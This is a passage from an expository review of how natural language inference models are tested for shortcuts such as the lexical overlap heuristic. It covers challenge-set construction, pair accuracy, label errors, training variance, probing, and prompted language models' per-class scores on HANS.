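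## Choosing or building a test for a given shortcut

HANS fills in templates, and IMPLI replaces idioms with false definitions. Other researchers have made tests by adding words to existing pairs, replacing single words, filtering out easy items, scrambling word order, or paying people to fool a model. Some of these methods change a pair's wording but keep its label, to test whether a surface feature affects the model's answer. Others change the label while keeping most of the wording, to test whether the model detects a difference in meaning.

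### Adding words that change nothing

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) added tautologies to MNLI pairs without changing the correct label. For the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", the hypothesis became "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". Another version, meant to test the negation cue, ended in "and false is not true".

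All six models lost accuracy. Adding the ending "and true is true" lowered the accuracy of the best model in a 2017 MNLI competition from 73.7% to 58.3%. Its false "neutral" answers rose from about 9% of all pairs to 35%, but its other errors, which include every non-entailed pair it labelled "entailment", fell from 18% to 6%. About two thirds of the pairs are non-entailed, so its non-entailment accuracy with merged labels must have been at least about 90%. The extra words lowered the overlap and pushed the model away from "entailment", as one would expect from the low-overlap bias that Rajaee and colleagues later measured in BERT.

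The negation version did not isolate the effect of negation. It lowered accuracy by 19 to 35 points, but adding "and true is true" caused most of the same loss, and the negation version lowered accuracy by only 3 to 10 points more. Naik and colleagues found no increase in false "contradiction" answers, which the negation cue would have produced. The new words "false", "is" and "true" apparently mattered more than "not".

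### Replacing one word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) pairs premises from SNLI's training data with copies in which one word or short phrase has been changed. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" is paired with "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction. Three models that scored 85–88% on SNLI scored 52–66% on the new pairs, although the replacement words all occur in SNLI's training data. Estimated human accuracy was 94%.

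The set has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions. A system that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the study did, so the overall scores are hard to interpret. The scores by category are more useful. ESIM, one of the models that failed on HANS, scored 99.7% on synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" but 21.0% on ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th".

A model that answers "entailment" whenever most words match would produce this difference, but so would a model that has not learned which words exclude each other. ESIM scored 40% on word pairs that had never marked a contradiction in its training data, and 98.5% on pairs that had marked one at least 100 times. Single-word substitutions are therefore a good test of word knowledge, but a low score on them does not by itself show that a model relies on the lexical overlap heuristic.

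### Keeping only the hard items

Gururangan and colleagues released the SNLI "hard" subset in 2018. It required no new writing because it consists of the test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Filtering this way removes the help that the classifier got from the hypotheses, but it can create new cues. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a sign of those labels. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018) also found that labels in the hard subset become wrong more often once the original photograph is considered, so more of them may depend on debatable assumptions about the scene.

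Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested newer models on samples of 276 easy and 285 hard pairs. GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the easy pairs and 85.6% on the hard ones. Its accuracy fell 20 points from easy to hard pairs on the neutral label, but 7 to 9 points on the other labels. With neutral and contradiction merged into non-entailment, its non-entailment accuracy on the hard pairs was at least 85%, close to its entailment accuracy of 87%.

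The hard subset does not control for word overlap. A program that ranked each premise's hypotheses by overlap alone scored 44.6% on the hard pairs, above the 33% expected from guessing.

Ignatev and colleagues also replaced every premise with "Something is happening" to check whether the models themselves relied on hypothesis cues. A fine-tuned RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy pairs, compared with 28.1% of the hard ones. The hypotheses had evidently influenced its answers, even though it was trained on premise-hypothesis pairs.

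### Paying people to fool a model

To build *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave workers a passage and a label and had them write hypotheses until a current model answered wrongly or they ran out of tries. Other people then checked the label. One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The model accepted the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage.

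Workers wrote hypotheses in three rounds, each against a stronger model. The RoBERTa models used in the last round scored 91.0% on MNLI but only 20.4% on that round's test, where guessing would score 33%. The test score is low mainly because the test contains only items that had fooled one of these models. Just 8.6% of the hypotheses that workers wrote in that round produced confirmed errors, so the 20.4% does not estimate the models' accuracy on new text.

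Workers could use any trick, so a low score does not identify a shortcut. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later had to classify the development items by hand to find out which kinds of inference they required. Letting workers use any trick is better for finding unknown weaknesses, however. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often discover such weaknesses by chance or intuition, and a test built around a named shortcut will miss the ones nobody has thought of.

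### Pairs with similar words and opposite labels

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, which roughly means that each entails the other. A program swapped words within real sentences and kept the fluent results. One example contrasts "Flights from New York to Florida" with "Flights from Florida to New York". Swapping usually changes the meaning, so they balanced the Wikipedia part of the set by adding paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back.

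BERT, trained on question pairs from the website Quora, scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33.5% on scrambled ones, where always answering "paraphrase" would score 31.3%. With about 12,000 scrambled pairs added to its training data, BERT reached 85.0%, while a model that largely ignores word order stayed at 30.0%. BERT's low score therefore came from a lack of suitable training examples rather than an inability to learn from them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, describes a method by Liu and colleagues that also uses extra training to separate these two causes. Anyone who reuses scrambled pairs for NLI has to relabel them, because one sentence can follow from another without being a paraphrase of it.

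In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues edited test items by hand, usually to change the correct answer. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. They did this for ten datasets, none of them SNLI or MNLI. In one, a model has to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. For example, a sentence about two similar-looking chow dogs facing each other is true of its photographs, but changing "two" to "three" makes it false. The model scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, but got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. On four of the other datasets, people did nearly as well on the edited items as on the originals.

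Matched items like these are stronger evidence than a separate set of non-entailed pairs. A low score on a separate set may come from any feature its items share, such as rare words or long sentences, and a high score may only reflect a tendency to answer "non-entailment". The members of a matched pair have such features in common, so a rule that uses only shared features will give both members the same answer and get exactly one right.

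Matching does not remove every problem. The words that differ may themselves be a cue, for example if every non-entailed hypothesis contains "not". When a model accepts both members of a pair, the cause could be word overlap or another feature they share, as with HANS. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model is right in general, since nobody can write every possible edit.

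### Scoring both members together

*Pair accuracy*, P, is the share of matched pairs in which the model gets both members right. When one member is entailed and the other is not, any rule that gives both members the same answer scores 0%. A coin toss scores ½ × ½ = 25%, and a random choice among three labels scores ⅓ × ⅔ = 22%. For a set of k items with two possible answers each, a coin toss has a 1/2ᵏ chance of getting every item right. The photograph sets have about three items each, so chance there is roughly 12%, compared with the model's 30.1%.

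If a study reports only entailment accuracy E and non-entailment accuracy N, pair accuracy must lie between these limits:

E + N − 1 ≤ P ≤ the smaller of E and N.

Pair accuracy can be no lower than Youden's J (or zero, if J is negative) and no higher than the accuracy on the worse class. A model that scores 90% on entailed items and 30% on non-entailed ones has a pair accuracy of 20–30%, whereas one that scores 72% on both has a pair accuracy of 44–72%.

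The wrong answers are also informative. Ignatev and colleagues wrote 100 premises like "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and paired each with an entailed hypothesis ("The girl laughs") and a non-entailed one ("The dog laughs"). All the words in both hypotheses come from the premise, but only "the dog laughs" appears there as an unbroken sequence.

| "The girl laughs" | "The dog laughs" | Behaviour that would produce these answers |
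|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Non-entailment | Identifying who laughs |
| Entailment | Entailment | Lexical overlap heuristic, or a general bias toward "entailment" |
| Non-entailment | Non-entailment | General bias toward "non-entailment" |
| Non-entailment | Entailment | Accepting only unbroken runs of words |

RoBERTa got 65.5% of the items right, so its pair accuracy was between 31% and 65.5%. GPT-4o got 85% right when it judged the hypotheses against a picture generated from the premise, so its pair accuracy was at least 70%. The picture method was therefore better on this measure too, whatever the split between the classes.

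### Building a new test

The table suggests matched items for some of the shortcuts described earlier.

| Suspected shortcut | Items on which it fails | Matching items on which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap heuristic | Non-entailed hypotheses that reuse the premise's words | Entailed hypotheses with the same words in another order |
| Low-overlap bias | Entailed hypotheses in new words | Non-entailed hypotheses with equally few shared words |
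| Negation in the hypothesis | Entailed hypotheses with "not" | The same hypotheses with premises that contradict them |
| Prior belief | True hypotheses that the premise does not support | The same hypotheses with premises that do |

The work can then proceed in this order:

1. Define the shortcut precisely enough for a program to apply it. "Answers 'entailment' when all the words match" is precise enough, but "relies on surface features" is not.

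2. Write items on which the shortcut succeeds and items on which it fails, using the same material for both. Add controls that check whether the model knows the words. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, did this in a test of whether models infer "not all" from "some". They found that BERT treated "or" and "and" much like synonyms, so its errors on inferences from "or" may have had nothing to do with the kind of inference under test.

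3. Match length, vocabulary and plausibility. In the girl-and-dog items, the girl is a more plausible laugher than the dog. If the person always came first in the premise, a model could answer from the hypothesis alone. Adding the premise "The dog who greets the girl laughs" solves both problems, because each hypothesis is then entailed by one premise and not by the other. Templates also tend to produce odd sentences, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta" in the set by Jeretič and colleagues.

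4. Balance the labels, both overall and within each construction.

5. Run a hypothesis-only baseline and an overlap-only baseline. A numerical test by Naik and colleagues shows why. Its entailed hypotheses always add "more than" or "less than" to a changed number. The contradictions do so about half the time, and the neutral items are entailed pairs in reverse, so their hypotheses usually lack these phrases. Answering "entailment" when the phrase is present and "neutral" otherwise would be right on about two thirds of the items. No model in the study scored above 32%, but a model trained on similar items could learn this rule.

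6. Collect human answers and report them by class. If people also do worse on non-entailed items, the cause may be the labels or the sentences and not a shortcut.

7. Keep some items unpublished, preferably with different constructions and words. When Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to training pairs, one model's score on that ending rose from 51% to 69%. With "green is not red" instead, it scored 49%.

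### The procedure in a 2026 dataset

Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, followed several of these steps for HEntailment, a Hebrew NLI set of 173,460 pairs. They built it from existing Hebrew questions and answers, summaries and paraphrases. For example, they turned a question and its answer into a statement that follows from the source passage. A program made contradictions by applying rules to the entailed hypotheses, such as replacing a name, a number or an adjective. A language model then removed edits that were ungrammatical or that it did not classify as contradictions.

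Keinan and Tsarfaty ran a hypothesis-only test on each rule separately, which made faulty rules easier to find than an overall check would have. A classifier received only the hypotheses and labeled each one as edited or entailed, with chance accuracy at 50%. It scored 98% on negated verbs in one of the sources, so they dropped that rule and five others. On the rules they kept, its accuracy ranged from 52% for swapped names of people to 71% for adjective antonyms.

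On a balanced sample with all three labels, two hypothesis-only classifiers scored 0.407 and 0.424, where chance is 0.333 and the margin of error is 0.036. The hypotheses still contain some cues to the label, but fewer than in a Hebrew translation of MNLI, where the same methods scored 0.470 and 0.578.

Keinan and Tsarfaty took neutral hypotheses from other documents and chose ones similar in meaning to the premise, because a model could guess the label of an unrelated sentence from its topic. These hypotheses probably still share fewer words with their premises than the entailed ones do, so an overlap-only baseline is particularly important for this class. The contradictions are better matched, since each differs from an entailed hypothesis by a small edit, and they would be suitable for pair accuracy.

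Two native speakers labelled 105 test items of each kind. The table shows how often they and a prompted model each agreed with the official labels.

| Official label | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88% | 91% | 95% |
| Neutral | 96% | 94% | 80% |
| Contradiction | 63% | 81% | 46% |

The model's 46% on contradictions looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 63% and 81%. Some of the disagreement may be about whether "contradiction" or "neutral" is the right label. In one item, the premise gives an inflation rate of 66% for 1952, and the edited hypothesis gives the same rate for 1949. The official label is "contradiction", but the rate could have been 66% in both years, so "neutral" is at least as defensible. If the two labels were merged into "non-entailment", either answer would be correct.

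In the test portion, 42% of the pairs are entailed, so always answering "non-entailment" would score 58% with merged labels. The filtering may also favour one of the models that Keinan and Tsarfaty later evaluated, because that model decided which contradictions to keep. Adversarial NLI has the opposite selection effect, because its test consists of items that its model got wrong.

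## What else can produce a low or a high non-entailment score

Shortcut use is only one possible cause of a low non-entailment score. The test may use grammar that was rare in the model's training data, the training run may have turned out badly by chance, or the official labels may be wrong. High scores need checking too, since a model can reach 100% on non-entailed pairs without using the premise.

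### Unfamiliar constructions

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned two models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on MNLI pairs with high word overlap. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
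| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

If RoBERTa-large predicted "entailment" whenever most of the words matched, it would fail on both sets. Joshi and colleagues trace the gap in scores to the way people build challenge sets. To change the correct label while keeping the overlap fixed, the builder has to change something else, which the model must also handle. In HANS, this is often a passive verb or an adverb such as "probably", and they say both are rare in MNLI. A low HANS score may therefore reflect difficulty with these constructions as well as reliance on overlap.

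They also argue that a good reader would pay attention to overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails that the actor paid the doctor, but not that the teacher paid the doctor. Replacing a shared word with a new one usually destroys an entailment, so overlap has a high *probability of necessity*. Its *probability of sufficiency* is low, because increasing the overlap in a non-entailed pair often leaves it non-entailed. A model should therefore be sensitive to overlap, and goes wrong only when it treats overlap as sufficient for entailment.

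The best defence of HANS is that the two sets differ in overlap as well as grammar. The MNLI subset includes every pair in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, whereas in HANS all of them do. In the SNLI experiment by Rajaee and colleagues, BERT scored 13.3% on non-entailed pairs at full overlap and 83.0% just below it. That gap is nearly the same as the one between HANS and the MNLI subset, and people wrote the SNLI sentences without templates. The close match is partly coincidence, because the labels at full overlap are noisy. Still, a single hypothesis word that is missing from the premise could account for much of the gap. If that word is often "not", the negation cue may also have inflated the MNLI scores.

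Subject-object swaps are further evidence against unfamiliar grammar as the explanation for low scores. "The senators mentioned the artist" has simple grammar, yet 100 copies of BERT averaged only 19% accuracy on such items. Unfamiliar grammar remains a reasonable explanation for other HANS items, because the controls on HANS cover how verbs are used but not whole sentence patterns.

BERT is nearly perfect on entailed passives, although unfamiliar grammar might be expected to lower accuracy on both classes. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found a reason why the errors might fall on one class. They took MNLI pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and made random spelling changes in 30% of the content words. Both models moved toward "entailment", whereas models that were merely confused should have spread their new errors evenly over the labels. Substituting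 characters raised BERT's accuracy on the entailed pairs by 35.5 points and lowered it on the contradictions by 23.9, even though the changes had reduced the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

A model that cannot parse a construction may default to "entailment", which would produce the HANS pattern. Unfamiliar grammar and the overlap heuristic are then compatible explanations, because unfamiliar grammar leaves the model without a better answer and the heuristic determines which wrong answer it gives.

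*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes a way to distinguish a gap in the training data from a weakness of the model. A researcher trains the model further on a small number of challenge items, then retests it on both the original and challenge tests. If the challenge score catches up and the original score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety. If the challenge score stays low, the model cannot adapt even after this training. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, for example in their mix of labels.

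McCoy and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). This suggests a gap in the training data, but MNLI lacks both the unusual constructions and the counterexamples to the heuristic, so the result fits either explanation.

A more direct check would keep the passive construction but remove the word overlap. "The doctor was helped by the boy" entails "A child assisted the physician" but not "The physician assisted a child." Neither hypothesis shares any content words with the premise, so a model that understands passives but usually relies on overlap should tell the two apart, while a model that does not understand passives should give both the same answer. The active premise "The boy helped the doctor" would control for knowledge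 of the synonyms.

Missing training data does not explain every low score. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a challenge test is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation it requires. They built artificial NLI datasets that provably meet this condition, and standard neural models still failed. Only models designed for the task, which combine the premise and the hypothesis piece by piece, did well, and even they made some errors.

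### Chance in training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Their accuracies on the non-entailed HANS items, in percent, were much less alike:

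| Non-entailed items | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap items | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – Subject-object swaps | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – Subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – Passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All subsequence items | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| All constituent items | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

A large test set does not reduce the effect of chance in training. With 5,000 non-entailed lexical overlap items, the confidence interval around one model's score extends only about a percentage point either way, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of items.

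Suppose a researcher compares two training methods by running each once. If the methods are equally good and both vary as much as BERT did, the difference between their scores on the lexical overlap items will have a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. Only a gap of more than about 33 points would be good evidence that one method is better. With five runs of each method, the required gap falls to about 15 points. Estimating a single method's average to within five points takes about 22 runs.

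In the original HANS study, BERT scored 16% on non-entailment lexical overlap items, 12 points below the later average, which made it look somewhat worse than it typically is. Its scores on subsequence and constituent items were close to the later averages.

The training software matters too. Bhargava and colleagues note that published overall HANS scores for BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%. They got 54% with a widely used training program, but 69% with their own, averaged over 16 runs. Half of the HANS items are entailed, so an overall score of 69% means that non-entailment accuracy was at least 38%, about three times the 12.9% that Joshi and colleagues found for the same kind of model trained on the same data.

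A low score that arose by chance still describes the individual model, though. If a copy of BERT labels 95% of the non-entailed items as entailed, it will do so for anyone who uses it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* suggests that the copies follow different strategies. When the weights of two copies were mixed in varying proportions, the loss on MNLI stayed low for every mixture in some pairs, but rose for the intermediate mixtures in others. This divided the copies into two groups. Members of the smaller group tend to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group are sensitive to grammatical units, which makes them better on the lexical overlap items but more prone to the constituent heuristic.

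Longer training may not help a model in the worse group. In paraphrase detection, a related task, models near the boundary between the groups drifted toward the better one, but those at the centre of either group settled more firmly in it.

A low score from one run is therefore good evidence about that trained model but weak evidence about BERT or MNLI in general. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether a failure is specific to one run. BERT trained in this way fails on passives, since no copy scored above 4%. Most copies also fail on subject-object swaps, but at least one got two thirds of them right.

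### Wrong and disputed labels

Stowe and colleagues found that 90% of the idiom non-entailments had the right label. They also checked samples of 100 entailed pairs from IMPLI's assembled part, where the intended label was right for 88% of the idiom entailments and 97% of the metaphor entailments. A perfect model would get roughly these scores, so roberta-large's 86.6% on the idiom entailments is close to the maximum.

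The effect of wrong labels depends on how good the model is. Suppose that a share *e* of the pairs labelled "non-entailment" are in fact entailed, and that the model's true accuracies are E and N. Its measured non-entailment accuracy will be

(1 − e)N + e(1 − E).

If 10% of the items labelled non-entailed are actually entailed, a model that is truly 95% accurate on both classes will score 86% on the non-entailed class, a loss of nine points. A model whose true accuracy is 40% on non-entailed items and 90% on entailed ones will score 37%, a loss of three. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain a very low score, but they can make a highly accurate model look mediocre.

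The share of wrong labels is uncertain. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around 90% runs from about 83% to 94%. The students who did the checking were also asked whether each relation was as expected, which may have made them more willing to agree.

Errors that many models share are a good place to look for wrong labels. All 100 copies of BERT gave the wrong answer on 526 of the 9,815 MNLI development pairs. In one of these pairs, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, but the official label is "entailment". In another pair, the label is right and all the copies are wrong. A rider in the premise leaves the horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. To tell such cases apart, people who have not been told the labels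 should judge the pairs the model got wrong, mixed with a sample of those it got right. On HANS, the linguists' high accuracy already makes wrong labels an unlikely cause.

Other labels are disputed because strict logic and ordinary conversation give different answers. "Jo ate some of the cake" is strictly true even if Jo ate all of it, but most listeners infer that some cake is left. Whether the sentence entails "Jo didn't eat all of the cake" depends on which standard the test uses.

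Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, built a dataset around inferences that go beyond what the text states. In one item, Diane asks Sophie if she would like to go to a party, and Sophie replies, "I am too tired." The hypothesis that Sophie would prefer not to attend counts as an implied entailment, and the hypothesis that she claims to be too tired counts as an explicit one. A language model they fine-tuned on MNLI accepted 96.5% of the explicit entailments but only 52.8% of the implied ones. When they fine-tuned it on SNLI instead, it accepted 94.3% and 50.0%.

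The models' results on implied entailments, which Havaldar and colleagues describe as random guessing, may instead reflect a stricter standard of entailment, at least on some pairs. The training data contained few examples of the looser standard, since implied entailments make up only an estimated 4% of the entailed pairs in MNLI and 9% of those in SNLI. If a test builder labelled all the implied pairs "non-entailment", the same answers that give the MNLI model an entailment accuracy of 52.8% would give it a non-entailment accuracy of 47.2%. Annotators could judge each pair by both standards to identify the disputed pairs, which could then be scored separately.

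### A perfect score from a constant answer

A model that answers "neutral" to everything has a non-entailment accuracy of 100%. This happened in a study of causative verbs by Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that Larry used the brakes. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he did something odder, such as jumping in front of it. Linguists explain the difference by the general principle that unusual wording suggests an unusual situation.

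Butnaru and colleagues wrote premises of both kinds with 15 verbs, including "melt", "break" and "open". They paired each premise with the hypothesis that the person did this in a normal, direct way, and with the hypothesis that the person did it in an unusual or indirect way. By the linguistic principle, half of the 188 pairs are entailments and half are contradictions. DeBERTa, a model of the same general type as BERT, had been trained on MNLI and answered "neutral" on all 188. The value of those answers depends entirely on the scoring:

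| Scoring | DeBERTa's score |
|---|---|
| Three labels, following the principle | 0% |
| Merged labels, entailment accuracy | 0% |
| Merged labels, non-entailment accuracy | 100% |
| Merged labels, balanced accuracy | 50% |
| Strict logic, by which every pair is neutral | 100% |

Butnaru and colleagues acknowledge that their labels come from theory rather than annotators, and that "neutral" may be the right answer by strict semantics. The human data they cite also support the labels unevenly. In experiments by the psychologist Phillip Wolff, people described direct events with the short form ("opened the door") about 58% of the time and with the long form ("caused the door to open") about 38% of the time. For indirect events, the figures were about 5% and 85%.

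If direct and indirect events are equally common, someone who hears the short form can be 92% sure that the event was direct (58 / 63), but someone who hears the long form can be only 69% sure that it was indirect (85 / 123). If direct events are four times as common, the 69% drops to 36%. It is therefore doubtful whether the inference from "caused the car to stop" to an unusual method counts as entailment.

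Whichever standard is right, these pairs cannot show whether DeBERTa understood them. A model that understood every sentence and applied strict logic would give the same 188 answers as a program that always prints "neutral". Pairs with an undisputed entailment, such as "The chef caused the butter to melt" and "The butter melted", would distinguish the two.

Gemini Flash-Lite, a prompted model, also answered "neutral" on all 188 pairs when asked directly. When prompted to reason first and consider what a speaker would typically imply, it matched 41 of the theoretical labels. When the prompt stated the principle and illustrated it with Larry and the car, it matched all 188. Butnaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but does not use it by default. They point out that its explanations varied sensibly from item to item.

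A simpler explanation is that the last prompt specified which standard to apply. It also nearly supplied the rule that the short form goes with "normal" and the long form with "unusual". A program could follow that rule without any information about how people stop cars and still be right on every pair in both classes.

### What "comprehension" adds to correct answers

High accuracy on both classes shows only that a model labeled most of the pairs in a particular set correctly. A model that comprehends passives would also be right with other verbs, in longer sentences and with the nouns swapped, and its answers would depend on who did what to whom. Researchers disagree about whether further testing can establish that a model meets these conditions or whether someone has to examine how it arrives at its answers.

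The case for testing draws on how people judge each other's understanding, as when a teacher checks whether a pupil understands the passive by asking for more examples and varying them. The same approach works for a shortcut, which by definition gives wrong answers on some pairs. If matched variations include those pairs and the model gets them right, it is not relying on that shortcut alone, whatever its internal workings. A rule that gave the right answer under every relevant variation would hardly count as a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues also mention the practical advantage that a behavioural test works on any system, including one with hand-written rules and no neural network to inspect.

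The main objection is that nobody can test every variation. Lee and colleagues argue that two models may behave identically while one uses sound reasoning and the other a fragile heuristic. The 100 copies of BERT are almost an example. Their MNLI scores were nearly the same, and without HANS nobody would have known how differently they treated word order.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) showed that this difference is visible inside the models, even on ordinary MNLI pairs. They took the ten copies that did best on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap items and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining two copies from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. Joining copies from different groups also reduced it little if the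 switch came early, but clearly lowered it if the switch came in the last quarter of the layers. The two groups seem to process sentences in much the same way until near the end, where they use the result differently.

A defender of testing can reply that HANS scores had defined the two groups in the first place. The internal comparison revealed a difference, but the behavioural test was needed to determine which group was better. Even the better group got only about half of the relevant HANS items right, so the internal difference did not imply comprehension.

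Evidence from a model's internal activations can also mislead. Butnaru and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from DeBERTa's activations whether a sentence was of the type "melted the butter" or "caused the butter to melt". In some layers the probes were 100% accurate, which suggested that DeBERTa represented the difference in meaning but failed to use it. However, the probes also separated the short form from control sentences such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt" with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy. These controls have similar grammar to the longer form but don't hint at an unusual method, so the probes had mostly been detecting sentence structure.

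Lee and colleagues want internal analysis to become a form of evaluation, and they ask that its claims be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. They find that none of four common families of methods, including probes, currently meets all three standards. They describe an imaginary translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron in this model that responds to doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. Researchers can tell which only by testing inputs that have one without the other, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. Those inputs are matched variations, so the internal approach needs the same kind of test items as the behavioural one.

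Changing a mechanism and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than finding a correlate of it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does this with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. It identifies components that help the model connect a displaced phrase to where it belongs, as in "the author who the judge advised", where "the author" is the one being advised. Strengthening these components by half raised overall accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and weakening them by a fifth lowered it to 51.6%. This suggests that the grammatical mechanism contributes slightly to the answers. Without separate scores for the two classes, it is also possible that strengthening the components mainly made the model less inclined to answer "entailment".

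Matched variations are therefore the better evidence for judging an NLI score today, and the claim of comprehension should cover only the constructions they test. Internal analysis would be stronger evidence if it could predict failures before anyone had tested for them. The work on mixing weights comes closest to this. It grouped the BERT copies using only their loss on MNLI, and the grouping predicted much of the difference in their accuracy on HANS's lexical overlap items.

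## How prompted language models score on each class

Changing only the prompt can shift a prompted language model's accuracy on either class by tens of points, so each score reflects both the model and the prompt.

### Eight models on HANS in 2024

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 3,000 HANS items for each of the three heuristics, and half of the items were entailed. The items are part of a larger collection called Shortcut Suite. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models. The table gives entailment accuracy, then non-entailment accuracy, in percent, for a plain prompt without examples.

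| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 |
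| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 76.9 / 40.0 | 72.8 / 46.4 | 60.6 / 25.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75.4 / 41.7 | 82.4 / 25.5 | 79.4 / 14.6 |

The prompt that Yuan and colleagues print for a HANS item offers three labels, two of which count as non-entailment, so random guessing would score about 67% on the non-entailed items. They put chance at 50% and describe Gemini-Pro's 47.2% as worse than random guessing. Only GPT-4 and Mistral-7B score above 67% on all three heuristics.

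LLaMA2-13B's scores on subsequence and constituent items resemble those of the 2019 models. Mistral-7B has the opposite imbalance, answering "entailment" on only 29% of the lexical overlap items, although half of them are entailed and all have full overlap. The same preferences appeared on a balanced sample of ordinary MNLI pairs, where Mistral-7B overused "neutral" and LLaMA2-13B overused "entailment". Part of the imbalance on HANS is therefore a general response bias.

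### What examples and step-by-step reasoning changed

Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with three solved MNLI pairs in the prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with both. Averaged over the three heuristics, entailment and non-entailment accuracy were:

| Model | Plain | Examples | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 / 85 | 94 / 88 | 96 / 85 | 95 / 85 |
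| Gemini-Pro | 83 / 65 | 95 / 53 | 70 / 70 | 85 / 47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 / 61 | 94 / 24 | 73 / 57 | 86 / 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 82 | 77 / 63 | 77 / 72 | 85 / 43 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 69 / 43 | 100 / 3 | 72 / 47 | 75 / 53 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98 / 16 | 92 / 24 | 55 / 58 | 66 / 40 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 70 / 37 | 59 / 56 | 66 / 41 | 71 / 38 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 79 / 27 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 28 | 91 / 14 |

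Adding examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's non-entailment accuracy by 37 points and LLaMA2-70B's by 40, but raised each model's entailment accuracy by about 30. No model's balanced accuracy changed by more than five points. The examples mostly changed how readily the models answered "entailment" and hardly affected how well they told the classes apart.

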